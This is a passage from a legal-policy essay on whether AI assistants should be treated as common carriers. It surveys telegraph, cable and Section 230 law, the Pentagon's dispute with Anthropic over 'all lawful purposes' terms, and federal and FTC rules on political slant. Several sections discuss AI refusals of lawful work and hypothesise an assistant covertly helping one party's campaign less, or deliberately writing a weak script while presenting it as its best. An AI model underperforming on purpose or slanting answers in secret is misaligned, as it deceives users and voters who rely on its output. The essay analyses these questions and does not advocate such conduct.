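Reid argues that a legislator who declared AI assistants to be common carriers, hoping to apply all these rules at once, would settle very little. He separates three questions: which businesses are common carriers, what common carriers must do, and what the First Amendment allows. People who invoke common carriage often answer one and assume they have answered all three.

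A business usually counts as a carrier if it offers to serve everyone. Reid points out that this test is circular, because a business can escape the duty to serve everyone by choosing whom it serves. The FCC's 2015 net neutrality rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites, but they applied only to providers that gave access to substantially all of the internet. One federal judge accepted that a provider would fall outside the rules if it openly sold a filtered service. An AI developer whose published policies exclude campaign messaging could make a similar argument.

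The duties vary just as much. New York's telegraph law of 1848 required companies to send messages in the order they arrived, but let newspapers send news of general interest out of turn. Broadcasters, which are not common carriers, have a stricter duty towards candidates than the judge in *Nye* imposed on telegraph companies.

The U.S. Supreme Court's constitutional rulings have also differed by medium. Five years after upholding the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion*, the Court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had attacked them. In the 1990s it upheld a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations.

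Ray finds the history of common carriage more coherent than Reid does, and he thinks courts could use it to decide who is a carrier. But he leaves open whether common carriers have weaker free speech rights than other businesses. So even on his account, the common carrier label alone would not settle whether a non-refusal mandate was constitutional.

### Cable's open channels

Cable television is a useful comparison because Congress required operators to carry other people's programmes and shielded them from liability in the same law. In 1976 the FCC required larger cable systems to provide channels for the public, schools, local government and paying outsiders. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that the agency lacked the authority to do this because the rules effectively made cable operators common carriers. Congress restored the scheme in the Cable Act of 1984.

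The act let local authorities require public access channels, on which residents could show their own programmes, as part of an operator's franchise. It also required systems with at least 36 channels to lease some of them to programmers with no ties to the operator. Operators lost editorial control over both kinds of channel. In return, Congress gave them immunity from libel, privacy, obscenity and similar claims over what appeared there. A mayor accused of theft on a public access channel could sue the resident who made the accusation, but not the cable company.

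Complaints about sexual programmes led Congress in 1992 to remove the immunity for obscene material and to let operators refuse "patently offensive" sexual material that was indecent but not legally obscene. An operator that carried such indecent material on leased channels had to put it on a separate channel, blocked unless a subscriber asked in writing to see it.

In *Denver Area v. FCC* (1996), the Supreme Court let operators refuse indecent programmes on leased channels but not on public access channels, and it struck down the blocking requirement. Justice Stephen Breyer's leading opinion distinguished the two kinds of channel partly by their history. Before 1984, operators had controlled the channels they now had to lease, so Congress was giving back some of that control. They had never controlled the public access channels, which cities had obtained in return for granting cable franchises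 and which local boards or nonprofit groups often supervised. Breyer also feared that an operator's veto over public access channels would mostly remove borderline programmes that deserved an audience.

An operator may now refuse an indecent programme on a leased channel, but it is not liable if it carries a libellous one. A legislature could treat an AI developer the same way, letting it refuse specified kinds of content and protecting it from liability for the rest. The legislature would have to define those kinds more precisely than "patently offensive", a phrase judges often disagree about.

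### A shield with no duty to carry

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites and other online services from liability for what their users post, without requiring them to carry any of it. Bhagwat (2025), in *Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers*, explains its two main provisions. Under section 230(c)(1), a service is not liable for harm caused by other people's content. Under section 230(c)(2)(A), it is not liable for restricting, in good faith, content it considers objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that content. A social network can leave up a false accusation against a candidate or take it down, and in most cases neither the candidate nor the person who posted it can successfully sue the network. The candidate can still sue the person who posted it. Text that an AI assistant composes is harder to classify, because section 230(c)(1) covers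 only information that someone else provides.

Congress designed Section 230 to encourage moderation. In 1995 a New York judge had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it screened some of them. If that ruling had stood, services could have reduced their risk of liability by not screening posts at all.

Several proposals would make platforms' immunity depend on neutrality. The law professor Adam Candeub argues that carriers have historically received relief from liability in exchange for serving the public, and that online platforms got this relief without giving anything in return. In 2019 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have removed the largest platforms' immunity unless they convinced the Federal Trade Commission that they moderated content without political bias. In 2020 the Trump administration asked the FCC to read section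 230(c)(2)(A) as protecting the removal of only a few kinds of content. According to Reid, the administration implied in its filings that a platform might lose this protection for deleting the accounts of self-proclaimed Nazis. Congress did not pass Hawley's bill, and the FCC never adopted the administration's reading.

Bhagwat calls the proposed bargain incoherent because Congress wrote section 230 to encourage platforms to remove lawful but offensive material, and a carriage duty would forbid them to remove it. He is right that the two do not fit together in one statute. But Congress could repeal the protection for moderation and write a new bargain, so his objection counts more against amending section 230 than against the general idea of a bargain.

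Reid's objection is harder to avoid. Taking away a platform's immunity does not create a duty to carry posts, because removing them is usually lawful even without immunity. A platform could therefore give up the immunity and keep moderating. If Congress added a real duty, the platform could challenge it under the First Amendment, and Reid notes that courts have heard such challenges from broadcasters and cable companies even though both accepted licences or franchises. Ray adds that the proposals reverse the historical relationship between duty and immunity. Nobody inferred telegraph companies' duty to serve everyone from their immunity; they received the immunity because they had that duty.

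### Britain and Germany

Both countries make broadcasters carry party messages but let them reject some. In Britain, where parties may not buy television or radio advertising, the BBC and the main commercial channels give free time to parties that field enough candidates. The ProLife Alliance, which opposes abortion, qualified for one broadcast in Wales at the 2001 general election. The broadcasters rejected its film, which showed prolonged images of aborted fetuses, as an offence against taste and decency. They also rejected versions with the images blurred, then aired one in which the word "censored" replaced the pictures.

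In *ProLife Alliance v BBC* (2003), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the BBC by four to one. Parliament had applied the standard of taste and decency to party broadcasts as well as ordinary programmes. The party had not challenged that standard, so the only issue was whether the broadcasters had applied it properly, and the majority thought they had. Seven years earlier, the D.C. Circuit had refused to let an American station even move Daniel Becker's similar advertisement to a later hour.

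British broadcasters have this discretion but are more exposed to lawsuits, because they have no equivalent of the *WDAY* immunity. They can insist that a party remove a libel from its film, but if they air the libel anyway, the victim can sue both the broadcaster and the party.

German broadcasters have less discretion. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1978 that they may reject a party's spot if it is not election advertising or if it obviously and seriously breaches the criminal law, but not because they consider the party's aims unconstitutional.

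The far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) tested this rule before the European Parliament election of 2019. Its first spot claimed that foreign "knife men" were attacking Germans almost daily and included the slogan "Migration kills". The public broadcaster ZDF refused it as incitement to hatred, a crime in Germany. Lower courts agreed, and in April the Constitutional Court declined to step in. The NPD then revised the spot. Another public broadcaster, rbb, refused the new version, but in May the Constitutional Court ordered rbb to air it because it was not obviously criminal. The judges considered only the spot, not the party's wider beliefs. The dispute took a few weeks and ended before the vote, which is rare in American litigation.

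German law makes a political party responsible for the content of its spot, and broadcasters tell viewers this. A broadcaster would therefore risk liability mainly if it aired a spot so plainly criminal that it should have refused it.

### Who bears the loss

| Regime | Who must carry | What the carrier may refuse | Who is liable for a libel | Who bears the loss if the speaker cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
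| US candidate broadcasts | Commercial stations, for federal candidates; any station that has admitted a rival | Almost nothing | The candidate | The victim |
| Telegraph | Companies serving the public | Messages the clerk knows to be sent in bad faith; under *Nye*, clear libels | The sender; the company if it sends what it should have refused | Usually the victim |
| Telephone | Companies serving the public | Service for some crimes, such as illegal gambling | The caller | The victim |
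| Cable access channels | Cable operators | Obscene programmes; on leased channels, indecent ones too | The programme's maker | The victim |
| Section 230 | Nobody | Anything | The user who posted it | The victim |
| British party broadcasts | The BBC and main commercial channels | Unlawful or seriously offensive films | The party and the broadcaster | The broadcaster |
| German party advertisements | Public broadcasters and national private ones | Obviously criminal spots, or spots that are not election advertising | The party | Usually the victim |

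In most of these regimes, the more freedom a carrier has to refuse content, the more liability it faces for what it carries. Section 230 is the main exception, since it lets platforms refuse any content and still protects them from almost all liability for what they carry.

The American judges who created these shields knew the burden they placed on people like Anderson. He had asked the police to intervene and looked into an injunction, without success, before he went to the telephone company. Witmer sympathised with Anderson but thought he should answer Jackson publicly or sue him for damages. As with the Farmers Union's claim against Townley, a damages suit was worth only what the speaker could pay. Judges accepted this because they expected that carriers, if liable, would drop lawful speech whenever somebody complained, which they considered worse.

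That is a good reason not to make carriers pay damages over particular messages, but a weaker reason to leave the victim with the whole loss. American telegraph companies sent nearly 200 million messages a year in the 1930s, and a tiny charge on each could have paid for a fund to compensate people whose defamers had no money. Because every customer would have paid the same charge, clerks would have had no reason to refuse a suspicious telegram. None of the regimes in the table includes such a fund.

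A victim also has to identify the speaker. No one ever identified the person who handed in the telegram about O'Brien. A hearing examiner for the California Public Utilities Commission (1967) recommended letting Pacific Telephone require people who ran recorded messages to identify themselves, and to give an address if they were not in the current directory. Gabrielli noted in *Anderson* that a New York court had rejected a similar rule, holding that the state had no interest in identifying people who made defamatory recordings to help others sue them. Anderson knew who was attacking him because Jackson advertised the numbers on the radio, but a victim of an anonymous recording might have had to go to court just to learn whom to sue.

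## The case for a duty to serve every lawful request

The telephone company that carried Donald Jackson's accusations against Bishop Anderson had little freedom to cut Jackson off, and people who want a similar duty for AI assistants agree with that rule. They argue that a few companies control the best AI models, and that people increasingly need those models to write, learn and campaign. They conclude that these companies should have no more say over lawful requests than a telephone company has over lawful calls. Otherwise, they say, a company can turn its commercial success into political power and forbid things that legislatures have not banned.

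### From economic power to political power

The law professor Eugene Volokh makes this argument for social media in *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?* (2021). He starts from services that nobody expects to take sides. The Postal Service may not refuse to deliver the Ku Klux Klan's magazines, FedEx may not turn away an extremist publisher's books, and Verizon may not cancel the Klan's recruiting number, even if the Klan advertises the number. In a close election, a small interference with one side's ability to reach voters could decide the result, so he thinks large companies "should be denied such power" whatever their politics.

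Volokh borrows part of his argument from the left. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate spending in elections, and Justice John Paul Stevens warned in dissent that wealthy corporations would drown out other voices. Volokh agrees with the majority that this worry cannot justify restricting a corporation's own speech, but he thinks it has more force when a company stops other people from speaking. Corporations supplied between 5% and 10% of the money that outside groups raised for federal elections from 2012 to 2018. He considers that contribution minor compared with the influence of the big platforms.

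The reasoning extends easily to AI assistants. A developer that bought advertisements against a Senate candidate would add only its own opinion to the campaign, and voters could discount it. If its assistant instead gave her volunteers worse help than it gave her rival's, it would make hundreds of people less persuasive, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Justice Clarence Thomas raised a similar concern in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute* (2021). Lower courts had held that President Trump could not block critics from the Twitter account he used for official business. By the time the Supreme Court acted, Trump had left office and Twitter had banned him, so the Court set the ruling aside as moot. Thomas, writing only for himself, found it odd to call the account a government forum when a private company could delete it at will. He saw a greater danger to speech in the "dominant digital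 platforms". He suggested that legislatures might draw on the law of common carriers, or on the rules that bar hotels and other businesses open to the public from discriminating among customers.

Adam Candeub argues that platforms owe service in return for their legal immunity. This fairness argument is weaker for AI developers, whom section 230 may not protect.

### How far the telephone analogy reaches

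Volokh would apply a carrier's duty only to what he calls hosting, meaning delivering an author's posts to users who visit or subscribe to the author's page. He would leave platforms free to choose what they recommend to everyone else, because recommending resembles a newspaper editor's work. People read the Los Angeles Times partly because its editors discard nonsense, and a duty to print everything would make the paper useless. Even for hosting, he calls the case for a duty plausible but far from certain, and describes common carriage as "only an analogy".

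Some of an assistant's work resembles hosting. If a campaign aide pastes in a finished speech and asks for a Spanish translation, the campaign has supplied the facts and the argument. But if the aide asks for a whole attack ad, the assistant chooses the details and the words, much as an editor or speechwriter would. A supporter of the duty can answer that, unlike a recommendation, the ad reaches nobody unless the aide asks for it.

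Volokh objects to discrimination between viewpoints, but a developer can refuse many requests without favoring any viewpoint. OpenAI's uniform limits on campaign messaging, for example, would satisfy his rule. His argument most directly supports a ban on closing a lawful group's account because of its opinions.

A non-refusal mandate also needs the principle that a company serving the public should not prohibit what the law allows. A Pennsylvania court came close to stating this in 1944, when it wrote, in a passage Volokh quotes, that utilities and common carriers "are not the censors of public or private morals". Volokh also cites two mid-century decisions that did not let telephone companies cut off customers merely on suspicion of illegal gambling. Under this principle, the aide would answer to the courts for any libel or fraud in the attack spot, and the developer's opinion of the spot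 would not matter.

### Concentration and dependence

The argument also depends on evidence that AI developers have power comparable to a carrier's. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) collected much of it in *AI Neutrality* for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre. They study foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. Anthropic received 40% of business spending on API access to these models, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%.

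These shares come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. They cover business customers, so they do not show which assistants ordinary voters use. The size of the market is less certain. Ramzanali and Rajan put spending on API access at $37 billion in 2025, but one of their footnotes gives only $8.4 billion for early that year.

The AI business favours large firms because training data and specialised chips are scarce, and because a model costs a lot to build but little to serve to each additional customer. Start-ups mostly rent models instead of building them. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) reports that nine in ten companies in a 2025 group at Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, were built around AI from the beginning, and that nearly all of them depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.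 Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted the 2015 net neutrality rules.

That dependence hurt Windsurf, which makes a tool for writing software, in 2025. Its default model was a version of Claude. In May, news reports said that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. Less than a month later Anthropic, which sells a competing tool, gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending access to some Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some frustrated users left for Windsurf's competitors, and the purchase later fell through.

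The episode shows that a developer can, at short notice, seriously damage a business that depends on it. Anthropic's reasons were commercial, so the episode is no evidence that developers drop customers over politics, but a supporter of the duty could fairly ask what would stop a developer from treating a political customer the same way.

### A neutrality rule for business customers

Ramzanali and Rajan respond with a model statute that would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination", a phrase adapted from the Communications Act, among similarly situated customers in price, access, speed or reliability. When computing capacity ran short, a developer could not favour its own products or those of companies it had invested in. It could not charge customers for switching to another model, or use confidential information from a customer's app to compete with that app. A developer would have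 to publish its prices and its policies on denying service. It could charge more for faster service, provided the tiers did not discriminate unreasonably.

The draft statute lets developers refuse service on several grounds. They need not serve companies that a foreign adversary controls, or anyone on federal sanctions, export-control or security lists. They may obey court orders and other laws, act against "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity," and respond to security incidents. (The literal wording is only that developers need not guard against such activity, but Ramzanali and Rajan clearly mean to let them do so.) Many deceptive political claims are lawful, so the exception for deceptive activity alone would let a developer decline a good deal of lawful work.

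The proposal therefore falls well short of a non-refusal mandate, although it uses the language of common carriage. It regulates how a developer treats one customer compared with another, without specifying what the model must write. The rule would probably forbid a developer from charging a company that builds software for Republican campaigns more than one that serves Democrats, but it would allow the developer to refuse to write attack ads for both.

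### Calls for common carriage outright

Matt Huber and Holly Buck want to go further. In a 2025 article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, quoted by Ramzanali and Rajan, they suggested regulating large AI systems like utilities and forcing them to provide access at reasonable rates.

In *llms should be common carriers*, the blogger vrypan (2026) argues that language models should have full common-carrier status. He writes that people increasingly use them as "the interface to the world's knowledge", and that the closest precedent is the telephone network. Its owners could recover their investment and make a profit, but they could not decide who made lawful calls or what services other companies built on the network. He thinks AI developers should likewise be free to charge whatever the market will bear, but paying customers should be able to use the output "for any lawful purpose". He adds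 that the public should keep the right to build on the models because they learned from centuries of public knowledge.

His main example is distillation, in which one company trains a new model on the answers of another company's model. He wants the law to protect this practice and accepts that prices would probably rise. Such a rule would cover what customers do with answers they have already received, so a developer could obey it and still let its model decline the attack spot. The comparison with lawful calls suggests that vrypan would dislike that outcome, but he does not explain why a duty to sell a service would include a duty to write particular text. Because he would leave prices unregulated, a developer might also evade the duty by charging a prohibitive price for work it disliked.

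### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful purposes"

The most powerful customer to make this argument is the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it.

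O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, report both sides' reasons. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the military wanted to use the model "for all lawful purposes" and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. He added that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and that the military had no interest in it or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". The company said the Pentagon's compromise wording would have let officials disregard the two safeguards at will.

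Parnell was making the carrier argument on behalf of a government buyer: the law limits what the military may do, and an unelected supplier should not add limits of its own. The argument is strong in the middle of an operation, when a commander cannot stop to negotiate with a vendor. But the original argument left legislatures to decide what was allowed, whereas here the customer, the department, would also have been the first judge of what was lawful. An ordinary user who breaks the law with an assistant's help may end up in court, but courts seldom review military operations, many of which are secret.

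Officials had threatened to cancel the contract, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that might have let the military use Claude without the company's approval. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to security. Only the Defense Production Act would have imposed anything like a duty to serve. In early March Hegseth applied the label, and his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

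Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, permanently barred a set of measures against Anthropic. She ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, CBS News reported in *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the company's exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains.

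Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation, which left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. He rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

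Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute is largely about sabotage and manipulation, and in her view it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20 Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

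The September ruling lets a customer stop buying a product and keep it out of its contractors' work for that customer, but it does not oblige Anthropic to serve anyone. For a company that depends on federal business, there may be little difference between losing that business and being forced to comply. The government can therefore use its purchasing terms to obtain much of what a non-refusal mandate would require, and the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted its own clause against refusals. Some people are active in the debates over both purchasing terms and mandates. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the department, proposed in 2021 to extend rules like net neutrality to other digital gatekeepers.

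### Rivals and open-weight models

A refusal does little harm if a comparable assistant will do the work, and at present one often will. OpenAI's share of the business market fell from half at the end of 2023 to about a quarter two years later, so customers evidently can switch. Anthropic's usage policy appears to allow campaign work that OpenAI's forbids. When Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI, Google and xAI already had contracts to supply the military with AI models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider.

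Customers can also turn to open-weight models, which other people can download, run and modify. A campaign that runs one on its own computers has no account for the developer to close, and it can retrain the model to remove many refusals. Some licences restrict use, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. That delay may matter to a company selling a coding tool, but should matter much less to an aide who needs a thirty-second script.

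The telephone analogy is weakest on access to an audience. A telephone line is valuable because of the people it can reach, and a campaign that was cut off from the network could not have reached the same voters by buying another telephone. An assistant helps to produce a message, which the campaign then sends through the same mail, telephones and platforms as before. Without its preferred assistant, the campaign loses time and perhaps some quality, but it can still reach the same voters.

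Supporters can point to Volokh's observation that mobile telephone companies compete vigorously and still have a carrier's duties, so a legislature need not find a monopoly before it acts. He is right about the law. But the duty is a light burden on a telephone company, which only has to connect the call, and competition still affects whether a heavier duty is worth imposing on an AI developer. Supporters can also cite Thomas, who remarked in *Biden v. Knight* that a traveller could always have swum the river instead of paying at the toll bridge, and that what matters is whether the alternatives are comparable. Several AI assistants are probably comparable for drafting speeches and leaflets.

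Ramzanali and Rajan argue that the problem remains even if the market leader keeps changing. They describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which each new leader has a monopolist's power for a few months, long enough to do lasting damage. This is more worrying during elections, because a candidate cannot wait until next year for a rival model to catch up. But the argument works only if the leading model is much better than the others at campaign work, and they offer no evidence that it is. According to Tech Policy Press' *Review of Amicus Briefs Filed in NetChoice Cases Before the Supreme Court*, a group of economists criticised a similar omission in the litigation over Texas's limits on content moderation. They complained that legislatures, and the appeals court that upheld the Texas law, had presumed market conditions without serious analysis.

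Competition would also not help if every developer refused the same thing. Volokh expects rival platforms to adopt similar restrictions because their employees, advertisers and business partners push them in the same direction. The Pentagon dispute offers some support for this, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that most of the AI field shared Anthropic's limits on military use. A legislature could limit the duty to lawful tasks that no comparable assistant would perform. Volokh points out that some defenders of wedding businesses that turn away same-sex couples accept a similar condition, under which the business might lose its right to refuse if the couple has too few alternatives.

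## The case for requiring politically neutral answers

Users may never find out that an answer is slanted, whereas they can see a refusal and try another assistant. Someone who asks which Senate candidate has the better health plan sees a few confident paragraphs, and nothing in them shows whether the developer trained the model to prefer one party's policies. Competition among developers does little about this, because users who haven't noticed a slant won't switch assistants to avoid it.

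Supporters of regulation argue that users take an assistant's answer as the best one the model can give. If the developer has tuned the model to serve a political aim without telling users, they argue, users aren't getting the product they think they are. Since July 2025 the Trump administration has issued or proposed four measures based on versions of this argument. Three set terms for the models that federal agencies buy. The fourth would treat undisclosed slant as deceiving consumers.

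### What users cannot see

Newspaper readers usually know their paper's politics and can take that into account, and its opponents can read the same edition and publish a reply. An assistant answers each user separately and in private, so a candidate whose health plan it disparages doesn't learn what it wrote and can't reply.

An answer can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true. For example, the assistant could describe one candidate's plan by how many people it would insure and the other's by how much it would cost taxpayers. A user would already have to know both plans fairly well to notice the imbalance, and people who know them that well seldom need to ask about them.

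There is some evidence that users rely on what they read. According to a figure that federal officials have cited and Sayyed (2026) discusses in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, people accept AI output unchecked more than 90% of the time. He points out that the figure shows reliance, not what people expect about a model's training. Although Sayyed criticises much of the administration's reasoning, he accepts the basic concern and thinks people who use AI for consequential decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it aims materially different from those they would reasonably expect. Voting is arguably such a decision, especially in judicial races and on ballot measures, where voters often have little else to go on.

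The argument so far supports a right to know an assistant's slant, but not a right to neutral answers. A developer that announced on every screen that its assistant was conservative, or progressive, would deceive nobody. Supporters of a neutrality mandate must also argue that labels would fail. They may be right, because a label can't show which sentences of an answer are slanted, and regular users stop reading notices. Labels also wouldn't give users a neutral option if all the leading assistants leaned the same way. However, some users would happily pick a partisan assistant, as some readers pick a partisan newspaper, and a mandate would take that choice away. The federal measures mostly require only disclosure, though their stated goal is often neutrality.

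### The executive order of July 2025

President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It directs the heads of federal agencies to "procure only those LLMs developed in accordance with" two Unbiased AI Principles. (An LLM is a large language model.)

The truth-seeking principle requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

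The order's principle of ideological neutrality requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of a dogma. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

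That exception allows two kinds of judgment. The first is a judgment that the user prompts, so an official who asks for a one-sided argument can have one. The second is a judgment that is "readily accessible", and the order told the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. A vendor could therefore build a political judgment into its model and sell the model to the government, as long as it disclosed this. That is hard to reconcile with the order's requirement that models be neutral and nonpartisan.

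Trump supported the order with three incidents, without naming the companies. One model had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and the Founding Fathers, in pictures users asked for. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third had produced the claim that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first complaint is about inaccuracy, the second about unequal treatment of similar requests, and the third about a moral opinion that many people find absurd. None concerns a candidate or an election. All three incidents were easy to notice, so they are weak evidence of the subtler slant that users would miss, and that slant is the better reason to regulate.

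The order does not apply to the assistants the public uses. It states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". It also gives nobody a right to sue the government over a breach, so a candidate who thought an agency's chatbot had slighted her could not sue the agency under the order.

### From principles to contract terms

That December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies spend money, told agencies how to apply the principles. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), says agencies must ensure that any new solicitation or order for a language model "includes contractual requirements addressing compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles". OMB repeated both principles but left out the reference to DEI.

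Most of the memorandum is about documentation. An agency has to ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary of how the model was trained and tested, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. If the agency wants more assurance, as OMB suggests it might for a public-facing chatbot, it can ask about system prompts, what the filters block, and the vendor's own tests of political bias. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any other government, including US states and foreign countries.

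OMB set no minimum score for models and no common test. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only "to the extent practicable". But agencies should make the terms "material to eligibility and payment under the contract", so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Under the executive order, the vendor then also pays the cost of removing its model from the agency's systems.

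National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages the agencies that run them to follow the principles where practicable. Agencies also do not have to apply the requirements to models they obtain under a free open-source licence. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA) then drafted standard wording and released the first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6. A contractor would have to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that its system followed the principles. GSA restored DEI as the example of a dogma. The contractor "must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the system's output, and GSA left out the executive order's exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily discover.

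In the March draft GSA also gave the government the right to test a system at any time with its own benchmarks, for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" among other things, and to keep those benchmarks secret. Secrecy would stop vendors from training a model to pass the test. It would also make a failing result hard to contest, which matters a good deal when experts disagree about how to measure political bias at all. (The same draft contained GSA's clause against refusals.)

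Contractors objected to much of the draft. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and postponed the clause to a later update of its main purchasing schedule. GSA published a revised draft on June 17. According to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, the new version again drops DEI but keeps the phrase "ideological dogmas". It says a contractor "must not intentionally introduce or embed partisan or ideological judgments" through its choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), system prompts or other configuration. This wording is clearer than the March version because the contractor does everything on that list before an official types a request. An official who asked for a partisan speech would probably not put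 the contractor in breach.

Comments on the revised draft closed on August 3. That day PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed several of the changes but asked GSA to phase the clause in and to fix obligations it considered unworkable for developers of open-weight models. GSA does not appear to have issued a final clause since. Parker Poe (2026) reports that GSA had left open whether to adopt the clause as a deviation from its existing purchasing regulation, through formal rulemaking, or both. M-26-04 still binds agencies, so the principles can appear in federal contracts without GSA's standard wording.

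### Slant as consumer deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business generally. In December 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14365 directed the FTC to explain how that law applies when a state requires companies to alter a model's truthful outputs. In response, the commissioners voted 2–0 on July 1, 2026, to seek public comment on a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

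Under long-standing FTC policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. The FTC therefore had to identify a promise that slanted answers would break, and it pointed to AI companies' advertising. It reasoned that the companies have told the public "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems aim to give the best output that technology and resources allow. Sayyed lists some of the slogans the FTC relied on, which came from the marketing of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and include "Like an expert in your pocket". In the FTC's view, such claims lead consumers to reasonably expect answers that are not "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives".

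Under the FTC's proposed policy statement, a company may break the law if it steers its model towards an aim that users did not request and would not expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the FTC's main example, in which a developer secretly trains its model to distort answers to factual questions to correct what it believes are "historical injustices". The developer's reason makes no difference. The law firm Steptoe notes that the FTC also mentions companies that give in to public pressure over politically sensitive answers or pursue their own policy preferences.

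According to Sayyed, the FTC's only evidence that any company does this is one news report about remarks by an Anthropic employee.

The theory does not cover several kinds of inaccuracy. Hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, are not deceptive in themselves, although a company could deceive people about how often they happen. Users may also ask for inaccurate output, such as fiction. The FTC accepts that a model has to balance accuracy against aims such as brevity and clarity. It also exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity and refusals to produce speech unprotected by the First Amendment.

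An attack advertisement is normally protected speech, so that last exemption would not cover a refusal to write one. But an open refusal hardly misleads anyone. If an assistant deliberately wrote a weak script for one party's candidate and presented it as its best work, however, it would mislead the campaign in the way the FTC describes. The theory therefore gives a campaign some protection against the covert favouritism that worries supporters of a duty to serve, without requiring the assistant to write anything.

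### What disclosure would have to do

A company can avoid liability by telling users the truth about what its model is for. The FTC would judge the disclosure by its effect on what users expect, so a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough. A single notice might not be enough either if later advertising contradicted it. The stronger the impression that the assistant gives the best possible answer, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure would have to be.

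This standard is stricter than the executive order's, under which a vendor may comply by publishing a system prompt or a specification. Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's published instructions for Claude would probably help considerably in showing a federal purchasing officer that a vendor complies. They might help much less under the FTC's theory, since few people who ask about a candidate's health plan will have read them.

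It is also unclear how specific a notice would have to be. Arnold & Porter asks whether it would be enough for a company to state that its outputs comply with applicable law, including laws against discrimination. Such a general notice would reveal almost nothing about how the developer had tuned a particular answer.

### The dispute with Colorado

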